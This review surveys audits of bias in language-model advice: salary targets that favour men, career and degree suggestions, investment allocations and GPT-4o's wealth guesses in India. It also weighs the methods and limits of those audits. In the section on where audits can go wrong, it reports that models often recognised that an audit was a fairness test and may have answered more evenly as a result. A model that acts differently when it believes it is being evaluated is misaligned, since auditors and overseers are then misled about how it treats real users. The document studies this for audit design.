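The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Born and colleagues used it for their 25 employment terms, which lowered the threshold from 5% to 0.2%. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the researcher accepts. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets the threshold for the first at 5% divided by 36, the number of tests. The threshold for the second is twice that, and so on. The researcher accepts every result down to the last one that passes.

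None of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants, with a 95% range of 0.002 to 0.092, which would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested.

Finding no gap is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to their data. Their analysis reliably detected the larger gaps but not those as small as the effects in dispute. They offer more persuasive evidence by testing whether the data could rule out a gap as large as one reported in earlier work. The data ruled out such a gap in hiring rankings and, narrowly, in hiring ratings, but not in rankings for lending or medical triage.

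### The Stanford name audit

Salinas and colleagues at Stanford Law School ran one of the broadest early audits of this kind. They mainly tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so the numbers are out of date, but later researchers still use much of the audit's design.

The requests covered five situations: buying something, predicting a chess match, predicting an election, ranking athletes and making a job offer. Most situations had several variations, such as buying a bicycle, a car or a house, for a total of 14. Each variation had three levels of context. The low-context version gave almost no details. The high-context version added a description, such as the make and model of the bicycle. The numeric version also added a figure that the model could use as an anchor, such as the bicycle's estimated value of $500.

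The researchers put 40 names into each of the 42 templates, ten each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They sent each version 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers. They asked for numbers because an earlier study using yes-or-no answers had found no gender or racial bias, and they suspected that its measure was too coarse.

Some of GPT-4's average answers for men's and women's names were:

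| Request | Low context (men / women) | High context (men / women) | Numeric context (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offer for a bicycle | $156 / $71 | $345 / $334 | $395 / $393 |
| Opening offer for a house | $372,145 / $327,982 | $283,536 / $294,703 | $449,562 / $449,525 |
| Salary offer to a lawyer | $83,218 / $79,580 | $70,900 / $65,665 | $128,990 / $129,595 |
| Chance of winning at chess | 50% / 50% | 85% / 79% | 76% / 76% |

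Given no other information, GPT-4 suggested offering a man more than twice as much as a woman for a bicycle. The offers also varied by race, with averages ranging from $226 for White men to $61 for Black women. In most of the situations, GPT-4 gave the worst answers for names associated with Black women. When the researchers averaged the results for each name, they found that the gaps were not due to a few unusual names.

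Adding a description of the situation nearly closed the gap for bicycles, widened it for lawyers, reversed it for houses and created one in chess. Giving a model more detail therefore does not reliably stop it from using stereotypes, because the detail can introduce new ones.

Numeric anchors usually worked much better. In the lawyer example, stating the candidate's previous salary of $128,000 shrank the gap to $605 in women's favour. Everyone in the test had the same previous salary, but in real life a woman's may be lower because of past discrimination. A model that anchors on it would carry that difference forward even while treating everyone identically. Anchors also failed in one case, where a new racial gap appeared when the researchers told GPT-4 how much money a city council candidate had raised. It gave White candidates a 52% chance of winning and Black candidates 45%.

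These results bear only indirectly on advice to users, because the user was the buyer or employer and the names belonged to other people. If a woman accepts a low offer for her bicycle, the user benefits at her expense. Names changed GPT-4's numbers, but the audit can't show what the model would have told the women themselves.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

Eloundou and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to users' own names. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), people ask ChatGPT for everything from résumé help to entertainment tips.

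The researchers took real requests and had the models answer them as if users with different names had asked. Real chats are private, so a second model, GPT-4o, read the answers and reported overall patterns. The study covered 66 kinds of task in nine areas and used names associated with women and men and with four racial or ethnic groups.

To measure stereotyping, the researchers gave the rating model two answers to the same request. The model assessed whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and did the same with the answers swapped. The researchers subtracted one stereotype rate from the other, so random differences, like those in the "ECE" example, cancel out.

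Averaged over all tasks, about 0.1% of answers showed harmful stereotyping. The rate reached about 1% in some areas with older models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story produced the most stereotyping, and the models tended to give the main character the gender the user's name suggested. The researchers found no difference between groups in overall answer quality.

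The 0.1% rate of harmful stereotypes that Eloundou and colleagues found does not rule out steady gaps in numerical advice, like the salary gaps that Born and colleagues found. Eloundou and colleagues averaged over requests of every kind, most of which have little to do with gender, while Born and colleagues chose a topic where gender matters a great deal. A rater who sees only one pair of answers would also hardly notice a salary gap. If a woman's answer suggests $118,000 and a man's suggests $120,000, neither contains a stereotype, and the pattern appears only in the average of many answers.

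### Where audits can go wrong

The most common complaint about these audits is that they allow only numerical answers, and Birchtree made this objection to the salary study. Tonneau and colleagues, who also restricted models to a number or a yes or no, acknowledge that this leaves out explanations, tone and safety warnings. A chatbot might give women and men the same figure but still discourage women from asking for it, or it might give different figures that would change if it had to explain them.

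However, the complaint does not account for every gap. Born and colleagues' first experiment used open-ended requests modelled on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach, and the suggested salaries were still higher for men. Using both formats, as they did across their two experiments, is better than using only one.

The effect of wording is harder to predict. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, changing "5" to "some" removed a difference, but when Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions in two ways, the comparison between Black and White applicants barely changed. The order of the applicants had more effect. Applicants listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049, though the data are not enough to confirm that the order effect was larger. In an audit that always listed the man first, the order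 effect could look like a preference for men.

Such details may help explain why name audits conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several, including the Stanford audit, where results were worst for Black women, and a study of 750,000 requests, where hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. The studies used different models, tasks and names, so nobody can tell from the results alone which of these caused the disagreement.

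Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names side by side and later asked what the request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked all the applicants equally every time, but they may have done so because they noticed that the applications were identical, since they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When the researchers disguised the comparison by adding applicants of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. An ordinary advice audit is harder to recognise because it sends one request at a time, though an unprompted "I am a woman" before a salary question might still look odd.

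Audit results can become outdated when a model is updated. Salinas and colleagues repeated their audit on GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. When the bicycle request gave little context, the gap in men's favour fell from $85 to $21. For the house, GPT-4 had suggested offering men about $44,000 more, while GPT-4o suggested offering women about $9,000 more. Vohra and Ravikiran cite 2026 work by Gao and colleagues that also found the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models. An audit therefore needs to state the exact model and date. Even then, its results may not match what people see, because most testers use a developer interface, and the public app can add its own instructions and filters.

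When one model grades another that had the same training, the grader may share its assumptions and miss biased answers. This risk is small when the grader only extracts a recommended percentage from a paragraph, and larger when it judges whether an answer is stereotyped or patronising. Eloundou and colleagues compared their rating model with human judges and found agreement above 90% on gender stereotypes, but lower agreement on racial ones. Testers can reduce the risk by hiding the user's gender from the grader when the task allows it, and by planting a few obviously unequal answers to check whether the grader flags them.

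## Pay and career advice to women and men

Audits of salary advice have mostly found that models tell women to ask for less than otherwise identical men. The average gap is usually between several hundred and a few thousand dollars a year, but one model's was nearly $16,000. It is less clear whether models also suggest different jobs or degrees to women. ChatGPT did in 2023, but several newer tests found little difference beyond what chance would produce.

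### Salary targets in 2026

In two experiments, Born and colleagues sent language models 86,000 requests for advice about negotiating a job offer. They recorded how much the models told candidates to ask for and what else the models told them to negotiate.

The first experiment used 6,000 requests designed to resemble real use. Their wording was modelled on requests that mid-level and senior professionals had made to an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. Each candidate stated their gender, was 35 or 45, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Other details were deliberately kept to a minimum, which left a lot of room for assumptions.

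Men got higher salary suggestions in all six combinations of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average. This is small compared with a manager's salary, but raises are often a percentage of current pay, so an initial gap can grow. If a man and a woman asked for the suggested salaries, and an employer agreed in full and gave both 3% raises every year, the woman would earn about $27,600 less over ten years. Few employers accept an opening request in full, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

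In the second experiment, Born and colleagues sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This time only the candidates' first names and pronouns signalled gender. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

All four models gave men higher targets than women, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The effect sizes, which compare each gap with how much that model's answers varied, ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's target would be higher than a randomly chosen woman's between 54% and 65% of the time, depending on the model.

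The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but most of that comes from Claude. The other three averaged about $2,500. Born and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the combined figure and put more weight on all four gaps running in the same direction. They also point out that companies update their models often, so the results apply to these versions and not to AI in general.

The models also gave men wider salary ranges to negotiate within. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women, and the average difference across the four models was $2,961. Born and colleagues take this as a sign that the models gave men more flexibility. Some of the difference could follow from men's higher targets, because a range of, say, plus or minus 20% covers more dollars when its midpoint is higher.

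### What else to negotiate for

In the open-ended answers from the first experiment, standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for women and men, but less standard items did not. Advice to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support, 69% of mentions of parental leave and 68% of mentions of mental health and wellness programmes. Advice to men contained 89% of mentions of client engagement, 64% of mentions of severance pay and 61% of mentions of company shares.

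The second experiment gives a clearer comparison because the models had to rank the same 25 items for every candidate. The table shows the items with the largest differences. The men's odds ratios are inverted so that readers can compare them directly with the women's.

| Item | Ranked higher for | Odds ratio in that group's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | Women | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | Women | 2.26 |
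| Flexible hours | Women | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | Women | 1.48 |
| Company shares | Men | 1.64 |
| Relocation help | Men | 1.59 |
| Severance pay | Men | 1.37 |
| Salary increases | Men | 1.33 |
| Technology and equipment | Men | 1.33 |

So the models not only suggested lower salaries to women but also treated raises as less of a priority for them.

The models ranked ten items higher for women and 14 higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no statistically significant difference. But with 80,000 requests, even tiny differences become significant, and Born and colleagues describe many of the individual effects as modest. The items in a ranking also depend on each other. If a model moves remote work and parental leave up a woman's list, other items have to move down, so some of the 14 items may rank higher for men only because a few others rank much higher for women.

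Overall, the more people associated an item with caregiving rather than breadwinning, the less important the models tended to consider it for men relative to women. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each item with the traditional role of a caregiver or a breadwinner, then compared these ratings with how much more important the models considered each item for men than for women. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. With only 25 items, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.86 to −0.45, but a similar relationship appeared in all four models.

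This makes it unlikely that the models ranked the items arbitrarily, but it doesn't show how they arrived at this ranking. The ratings might also differ in a country where, for example, every parent has a legal right to long paid leave.

### Four models from 2024

Sorokovikova and colleagues tested salary advice a year earlier on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. The salary test was the last of three experiments, which they arranged to move gradually from school knowledge to money.

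The first two experiments, on answering and marking test questions, used 1,800 multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects. Identity barely affected the models' own scores, but the clear differences in marking all favoured women. To save money, the researchers ran each version of these experiments only once.

In the third experiment, a user said they were applying to be a junior or senior "Specialist" in business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences in Denver, Colorado. The user asked what salary to request, and the model had to reply with only a dollar figure. Sorokovikova and colleagues chose Denver because they considered it more typical than the San Francisco area, where technology companies push up pay. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, job and identity.

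They then compared the answers in ten pairs for each combination of model and job: one pair of women and men, six of ethnic groups and three of types of migrant. Across the ten jobs and four models, 111 of the 400 pairs differed significantly.

The charts in the paper mark 12 of the 40 pairs of women and men as significant:

| Model | Significant differences between women and men |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 of 10 |
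| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1 of 10 |

Chance alone would produce about two clear differences, so the models did treat women and men differently in some cases. The marks don't show which sex got the higher figure, but the researchers describe cases in which women's salaries were substantially lower. The other 28 comparisons showed no clear difference, although with 30 answers per group, a modest one could easily go undetected.

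Nine of the 12 differences involved senior jobs. Five of the 12 were in medicine, three in law, three in business and one in social sciences. This breakdown deserves little weight because it changed when the researchers lowered the temperature from 0.6 to 0.1, which makes answers less varied. At the lower setting, eight comparisons were significant, including three in engineering, which had none at the higher setting. Only four comparisons were significant at both settings.

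Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the identities with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the biases tend to add up, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to gender.

### The $120,000 example

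Many people know this study for an example in which OpenAI's o3 told a woman to ask for $280,000 and an otherwise identical man to ask for $400,000. The example comes from screenshots that The Next Web credits to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the study's authors.

The figures are very different from those in the paper, which did not cover o3. Its salary charts have no markings above $150,000. The gap of $120,000 is about 50 times the average gap in the first experiment by Born and colleagues, and more than seven times the gap they found for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The screenshots may well be genuine, but with only one answer to each request, they are almost no evidence of what o3 usually told women and men.

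The article also describes experiments that are not in the paper. It reports that the researchers tested advice on career choices, goal-setting and behaviour, and that the models responded differently to women and men "across the board".

### Earlier versions of ChatGPT

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test that was much larger than either of these and had less alarming results. In June 2024, the researchers sent four versions of ChatGPT 395,200 requests about a recent graduate negotiating a salary at Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major, and wrote half the requests as the graduate and half as the hiring manager.

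When the graduate asked, all four versions suggested a higher salary for "he/him" than for "she/her". The average gap was between $783 and $1,324, or about 1% of the suggested salary.

When the manager asked what to offer, none of the four gaps was statistically significant by the researchers' test, and two favoured women. The test was unusually strict, because the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons and then divided the usual 5% threshold by 100. According to the results table in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, the two gaps that favoured women, $339 and $551, would have passed the usual 5% threshold with only the correction for the number of comparisons. The same models may therefore have slightly favoured men when advising the candidate and women when advising the employer.

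The models gave graduates who stated "he/him" figures about $1,450 to $3,200 higher than graduates who didn't mention pronouns. Graduates who stated "she/her" also got higher figures, by about $330 to $2,360, though the two smallest of these increases were not significant. In three of the four versions, "they/them" got more than "she/her". So the models raised their figure for almost anyone who stated pronouns, including women, but raised it more for men. One possible reason is that stating pronouns reveals something about the writer besides their gender.

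Other details about the graduate mattered much more than pronouns. Compared with naming no subject, a computer science degree raised the suggested salary by about $6,000 on average, while a history degree lowered it by about $12,600. A degree from Harvard added $7,100. A degree from Hogwarts, the wizard school in the Harry Potter books, added about $1,400, slightly more than the largest gap between men and women.

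Degrees in education and nursing, which more women than men study, lowered the suggested salary by about $9,200 and $6,000 respectively. Most people would accept the subject of a degree as a reason for different pay. But if women mention these subjects more often, they would get lower salary suggestions on average, a demand-side difference that an audit cannot detect by changing only the pronoun.

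Geiger and colleagues decline to call the models either biased or unbiased. Their main worry is that the advice is unreliable for everyone. For example, if a graduate and a manager both followed GPT-4's advice, they would start their negotiation about $23,000 apart on average. Other versions produced quite different gaps.

### Which jobs and degrees models suggest

Salary advice applies once the user has chosen a job. Models could have a larger effect on women's pay before then, by suggesting different jobs to women than to men.

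Salinas, Shah and colleagues ran the best-known early test, reported in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023). (This is a different Salinas from the lead author of the Stanford name audit.) They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and Meta's first LLaMA model to suggest jobs for a friend who had just lost theirs. They varied the friend's pronoun and, in most requests, mentioned one of 20 countries that the friend might have to return to.

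ChatGPT and LLaMA both suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often for women, and trades such as plumbing, welding and electrical work more often for men. In two of the three prompt wordings, ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse, labouring or delivery work for men than for women. The differences between LLaMA's suggestions for men and women were all under 10 points.

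However, for most countries, the median salaries that ChatGPT attached to its suggestions for men and women were within a few thousand dollars of each other, and some of the larger gaps favoured women. When the request mentioned no country, for example, the median was $45,000 for women and $33,000 for men. The researchers compared the suggestions with US labour statistics and found that they often reflected the real split between men and women across occupations, but understated the pay gap. A model can therefore steer women toward traditional jobs without suggesting lower pay overall.

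Nationality made a bigger difference than gender. In all three wordings, fewer than 15% of ChatGPT's answers for Mexicans included software or engineering jobs. For every other nationality, over 90% did in two of the three wordings.

Some newer tests of job suggestions have found much smaller gender differences. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared the jobs that models suggested for matched men's and women's résumés. It measured the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of job titles they share by the number of different titles across both. GPT-4o Mini's top-five lists for men and women scored 0.527, so they typically had three or four titles in common.

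Swapping the gender changed the model's answer no more than asking again with the same résumé, which produced two lists that scored 0.517. This check covered only one model and eight résumés, but without it a reader could mistake ordinary randomness for different treatment.

The study found that models were slightly more likely to put a managerial job first for men. But the men's résumés contained more phrases such as "board committee chair", so the models may have been responding to signs of leadership rather than gender.

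*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) tested a model that suggested human resources jobs to five women and one man, and operations, technical or manufacturing jobs to three women and six men. It suggested product, data and research jobs to 12 women and 12 men. The split fits a stereotype, but one at least this uneven would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The study describes the result as a subtle reflection of cultural patterns. That could be true, but the sample is too small to confirm it or rule it out.

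*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) also reported a mostly negative result. It measured how much information the answers to real users' questions contained and found no large, systematic advantage for either gender, contrary to its researchers' expectations. However, it gives examples of career advice in which the jobs suggested to women were less competitive. Both findings can be right, because the amount of information in an answer is a poor measure of steering. For example, advice on becoming a dental assistant can be as informative as advice on becoming a dentist.

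The strongest newer evidence of steering comes from advice to students. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), versions of Llama and Google's Gemma recommended universities and programmes to people with different profiles. Both models' recommendations matched men's interests better than women's. The models tended to recommend engineering to men, and social policy to women and transgender users. Gemma's recommendations matched transgender users' interests especially badly, and a transgender user who asked about computer science was more likely to get an unrelated suggestion such as social work.

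The pattern continued when the request stressed a strong background in engineering. This is a more serious failure than the ones in the salary studies. Without information about a candidate's priorities, a model has to guess or ask, but these students had said what they were good at, and group averages cannot justify overriding that.

Career suggestions can also be slanted when they are the same for women and men. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared career essays that a model wrote under a deliberately biased instruction and a neutral one. Under the biased instruction, 93.5% of the essays about women featured stereotypically female occupations, and none featured a stereotypically male one. Under the neutral instruction, the essays about women and men were much more alike, but because both gave a similar, typically male picture of a career. These essays would rate as close to fair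 on a test that only compares women with men.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main results on pay. A positive figure means that men got the higher suggestion.

| Study | Who asked | Gender cue | Answer format | Men's figure minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, 2024 | Candidate | Stated pronouns | Dollar figure only | $783 to $1,324 |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2024 | Employer | "He" or "she" | Dollar figure only | −$551 to $331 |
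| Sorokovikova and colleagues, 2025 | Candidate | Stated sex | Dollar figure only | 12 of 40 comparisons significant |
| Born and colleagues, 2026, first experiment | Candidate | Stated gender | Open-ended | $2,408 |
| Born and colleagues, 2026, second experiment | Candidate | Name and pronouns | Salary, range and ranking | $1,594 to $15,915 |

When models advise the candidate, the average gaps in the table favour men, even though the studies used different models, cues and jobs. Outside the table, however, an Oxford study found one model that suggested slightly higher pay to women. Tonneau and colleagues, who included salary requests in their tests, found that the direction of a gap often depended on the type of cue.

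The choice of model probably has the largest effect on the size of the gap. Born and colleagues sent the same requests to all four models, so only the choice of model can explain why one model's gap was ten times another's. The effect of the type of cue is harder to assess from these studies, because Born and colleagues also changed the answer format when they switched from stated gender to names between their two experiments.

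Whether models appear to favour women or men can also depend on the exact question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models acting as hiring managers rated women as more qualified and more worth hiring than men in almost all the tests. In almost all of them, they also gave women lower pay. The researchers asked about hiring and pay separately, so the lower pay was not a result of earlier decisions to hire more women.

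These pay results also conflict with those of Geiger and colleagues, who found no advantage for men when an employer asked. This may be partly because Geiger and colleagues tested only one post at one famous company, which the models may have associated with a fairly definite salary. A vaguer job, like the "Specialist" posts in Denver, gives the models less information for estimating pay. The Stanford name audit is consistent with this explanation, since the gap in its offers to lawyers almost disappeared once the request included a previous salary.

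The format of the answer can change the apparent size of a gap even when the advice is the same. The ChatGPT versions that Geiger and colleagues tested mostly answered in multiples of $5,000. GPT-4o's median suggestion was $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, but its averages differed by only $809. Two of the other versions had identical medians for men and women, although their averages differed by about as much as GPT-4o's. Comparing only medians could therefore show a $5,000 gap for one model and no gap for another, even though their average gaps were nearly the same.

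## Saving and investing advice to women and men

Most audits of investment advice have found that models advise women to put slightly less into shares than otherwise identical men. When only the stated gender changes, the average gap is no more than about two percentage points of the portfolio. People invest for decades, though, so the gap can add up. Advice also differs because women and men ask for different things. One audit of 32 models found no gender discrimination. Some human advisers seem to treat women and men more differently than the models do.

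### One changed word

Foltyn and Olsson report that their 1.8-point gap, an average over 33 models, persisted across companies, model generations, and simpler and more complex models. Choosing a newer or more advanced chatbot is therefore not a reliable way to avoid it. The persistence also suggests that the gap does not come from a few extreme models, unlike the average gap in the salary tests by Born and colleagues, which one extreme model produced.

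By contrast, *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence of gender discrimination. The researchers asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in gender, home country, attitude to risk, investment experience and interest in sustainable investing. The models generally took account of the important characteristics when recommending how much risk to take.

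Both results could be right. The profiles that Fieberg and colleagues used stated the investor's attitude to risk, which left less for the models to infer from gender. The gap that Foltyn and Olsson found also shrank when they gave the models more information about the investor. Or Fieberg and colleagues may have missed a small gap, since random variation between answers can easily hide one of under two points.

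### What 1.8 points could cost

A rough calculation shows what the gap could mean for a saver. Suppose that shares return 4 percentage points a year more than the safer part of a portfolio. Holding 1.8 points less in shares then lowers the yearly return by:

0.018 × 4 = 0.072 percentage points

If a man's portfolio earns 6% a year, the woman's earns 5.928%. Suppose each of them invests $50,000 and leaves it for 40 years:

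man: $50,000 × 1.06⁴⁰ ≈ $514,300

woman: $50,000 × 1.05928⁴⁰ ≈ $500,500

She ends up with about $13,800 less, or 2.7%. If they each saved the same amount every year instead, the gap would be a little under 2%, because later payments have less time to grow.

The cost depends heavily on the assumption that shares return 4 percentage points more than safer assets. If the gap were 8 points, the cost would roughly double, and if shares did worse than safer assets over those 40 years, the woman would end up with more money. She also takes slightly less risk.

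### Requests that savers wrote themselves

Foltyn and Olsson wrote the messages in their audit themselves. Choukhmane and colleagues collected theirs from 1,000 US adults, then removed respondents whose messages were too vague or seemed to come from an AI, which left 952. Each person wrote one message describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between shares and safer options.

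The descriptions in the messages averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount. A human adviser would normally ask for much more information before recommending anything, but GPT-5.2 had to answer from the message alone.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where one of the researchers works, women more often wrote "family", "grocery", "credit" and "loan", while men more often wrote "portfolio", "equity", "strategy" and "crypto". In line with this difference in wording, women's messages drew more suggestions to keep money in safe, accessible accounts and build an emergency fund, and men's drew more aggressive investment advice.

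#### Separating the writer from the label

Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender, so the label was often wrong.

They could therefore estimate the effects of the writer and the label together with a regression, which in words is:

change in recommended share = author effect × (1 if a woman wrote the message) + label effect × (1 if the label says "woman") + average for similar savers + leftover variation

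"Similar savers" are people in the same age, income and employment groups. The author effect is the demand-side difference, and the label effect is the supply-side difference.

The researchers did the same for race, with labels such as "I am Black". The table shows each effect on the recommended share in diversified stock funds, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Author effect | Label effect |
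|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Black compared with White savers | +0.66 | +0.03 |
| Asian compared with White savers | −0.65 | −0.16 |

Both gender effects have a standard error of 0.15, so the true label effect probably lies between about −0.8 and −0.25. This effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

The race labels had no clear effect. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train their models more strictly against treating people differently by race than by gender. They also point out that such training would teach a model to handle explicit statements like "I am Black" carefully, so a name or a dialect might still change the advice. The result is less certain for Asian savers than for Black savers, because the data can't rule out a label effect of about −0.5, close to the one for gender.

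The labels affected only some of the advice. GPT-5.2 advised women to put slightly less than men into individual company shares, crypto, gold and similar assets because of what they wrote, and the label made no difference. Neither the messages nor the labels had an effect distinguishable from zero on the share of income it recommended saving, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

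Other details in a message mattered more than the gender label. GPT-5.2 recommended about 2.1 points less in shares to people who mentioned their attitude to risk than to similar savers who didn't. Mentioning inflation, recession or other economic conditions lowered the figure by about 2 points. Saying what she wants from her investments may therefore change the advice a woman gets more than the word "woman" does, though the label could also have some effect.

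#### Following the advice for a lifetime

To find out how these differences might add up, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who took the model's advice every year from the age of 22. Each year, the simulation:

1. picked a set of messages by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status;
2. replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's own;
3. sent the messages to GPT-5.2, then used a second model to turn the advice into dollar amounts;
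4. had the person follow the advice exactly;
5. drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, which set the starting point for the next year.

The simulation ran once with only women's messages and once with only men's. The simulated people had the same luck with jobs and markets in both runs, so any difference in their wealth had to come from the messages and the advice.

Average wealth at 60 was about $60,000 (4.1%) lower with women's messages than with men's. People saved almost the same amount in both runs, but the women's messages led them to hold an average of 2.94 percentage points less in stocks between the ages of 22 and 60. This gap appeared at every age and income level, including after about 45, when GPT-5.2 sensibly began to lower everyone's allocation to stocks.

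The advice also varied with characteristics other than gender. Messages from people who got at least one question wrong on a short test of financial knowledge led to 4.1% less wealth than messages from people who got everything right. For people who had never used AI for financial advice, the shortfall was 5.7%, mostly because the model advised them to save less.

All these groups might still do better with the advice than without it. On average, respondents held about 30% of their savings in shares, and a third owned none, while GPT-5.2 recommended an average of about 65%. A woman who followed its advice for years would probably hold much more in shares than the typical respondent, though slightly less than a man who did the same. This doesn't excuse the gap, but some women could lose more by avoiding chatbots than they lose from the gap.

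#### Why the yearly and lifetime figures don't combine

The label accounted for about a third of the gap in a single year, but Choukhmane and colleagues warn against inferring from this that the model caused a third of the 4.1% lifetime gap and women's messages caused the rest.

One reason is that the two gaps come from different messages. The lifetime simulation used the messages as people wrote them, including those in which a woman mentioned being a wife or mother. The label experiment left those messages out and added an explicit statement of gender to the rest. GPT-5.2 may respond differently to "I am a woman" than to a passing mention of a husband.

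The label effect is also a change in one year's recommendation, while the simulated gap of 2.94 points is an average over almost four decades. If the combined yearly effect of 1.50 points added up over 38 years, women would end up with 57 points less in shares. The simulated gap is about a twentieth of that, presumably because each year's advice also depends on what the person already owns. The wealth gap depends on when people hold the shares and how well the market does in those years.

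For similar reasons, the label effect of 0.54 points doesn't contradict Foltyn and Olsson's 1.8. Foltyn and Olsson asked how to divide a person's savings. The savers in the simulation usually already had a portfolio, and GPT-5.2's advice tended to cover where to put new savings without suggesting changes to the old ones. A label that affects only the new money can't change the whole portfolio much in one year.

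### Guessing what people own in India

A model can also treat women and men differently before it gives any advice, by assuming that one group has more money. In one test, GPT-4o guessed that men in India had 60.1% more money than comparable women. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) provides the full results.

The dataset contains 31,734 answers about invented people. Their profiles varied by gender, age, education and employment, and some also named a caste or one of 777 districts. For each person, GPT-4o gave advice and estimated their wealth, monthly income and savings, both now and after following the advice. Mahajan adds the three estimates together and calls the sum "total resources".

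The figures before the advice are GPT-4o's estimates for hypothetical people, and the figures after it are the model's predictions of how well its advice would work. They reflect the model's assumptions about women and men, but don't measure how much anyone would gain or lose.

The table gives total resources in thousands of rupees. The rows without a district are for the profiles that also left out caste.

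| Profiles | Before advice (women / men) | Men's advantage | After advice (women / men) | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No district, mean | 165.4 / 264.7 | 60.1% | 263.6 / 386.9 | 46.8% |
| No district, median | 25 / 27 | 8.0% | 100 / 120 | 20.0% |
| District named, mean | 23.0 / 23.6 | 2.5% | 70.2 / 75.7 | 7.9% |
| District named, median | 12 / 12 | 0% | 65 / 75 | 15.4% |

The 60.1% gap in GPT-4o's average estimates is not typical. The median woman and the median man differed by only 8% before the advice. A minority of profiles with very high estimates raised the averages, and many of those profiles were probably of older people. On average, GPT-4o guessed that a 25-year-old had about 14,000 rupees in wealth and that a 70-year-old had about 700,000.

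Age also complicates the most hopeful result, which is that the gap almost disappeared when the profile named a district. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it doesn't know where someone lives. But the profiles with districts were all 25 years old, according to the paper's tables, while the others ranged from 18 to 70. (The text says that a different set of profiles had a fixed age, but the number of prompts fits the tables: 777 districts with 30 combinations of gender, education and employment make 23,310 prompts, which leaves room for only one age.)

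Leaving out older people would shrink the average gap even if the district made no difference. Among 25-year-olds with no district, the median gap was zero before the advice and only 6.7% after it; with a district, it was 15.4% after the advice. The data therefore don't establish that naming a district makes GPT-4o treat women and men more equally. A fair test would compare people of the same age with and without a district.

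One difference remained clear even with a district. GPT-4o estimated that men's monthly income was 7.5% higher than women's at the start and would be 19.4% higher after they followed the advice, so it predicted that the advice would help men's incomes more.

#### What the advice was about

Mahajan also searched the answers for words related to particular topics. These are the results for the profiles without a district or caste:

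| Topic | Answers to women | Answers to men |
|---|---|---|
| Investments of any kind | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Riskier assets, such as shares or crypto | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| Government schemes | 36.0% | 30.6% |
| Credit and debt | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Insurance | 24.9% | 29.9% |
| Family and dependants | 12.8% | 8.5% |

Most of these differences are modest, and the one for riskier assets could be due to chance. That difference was larger and much clearer in profiles that included a district, where riskier assets came up in 33.5% of answers to women and 42.9% of answers to men.

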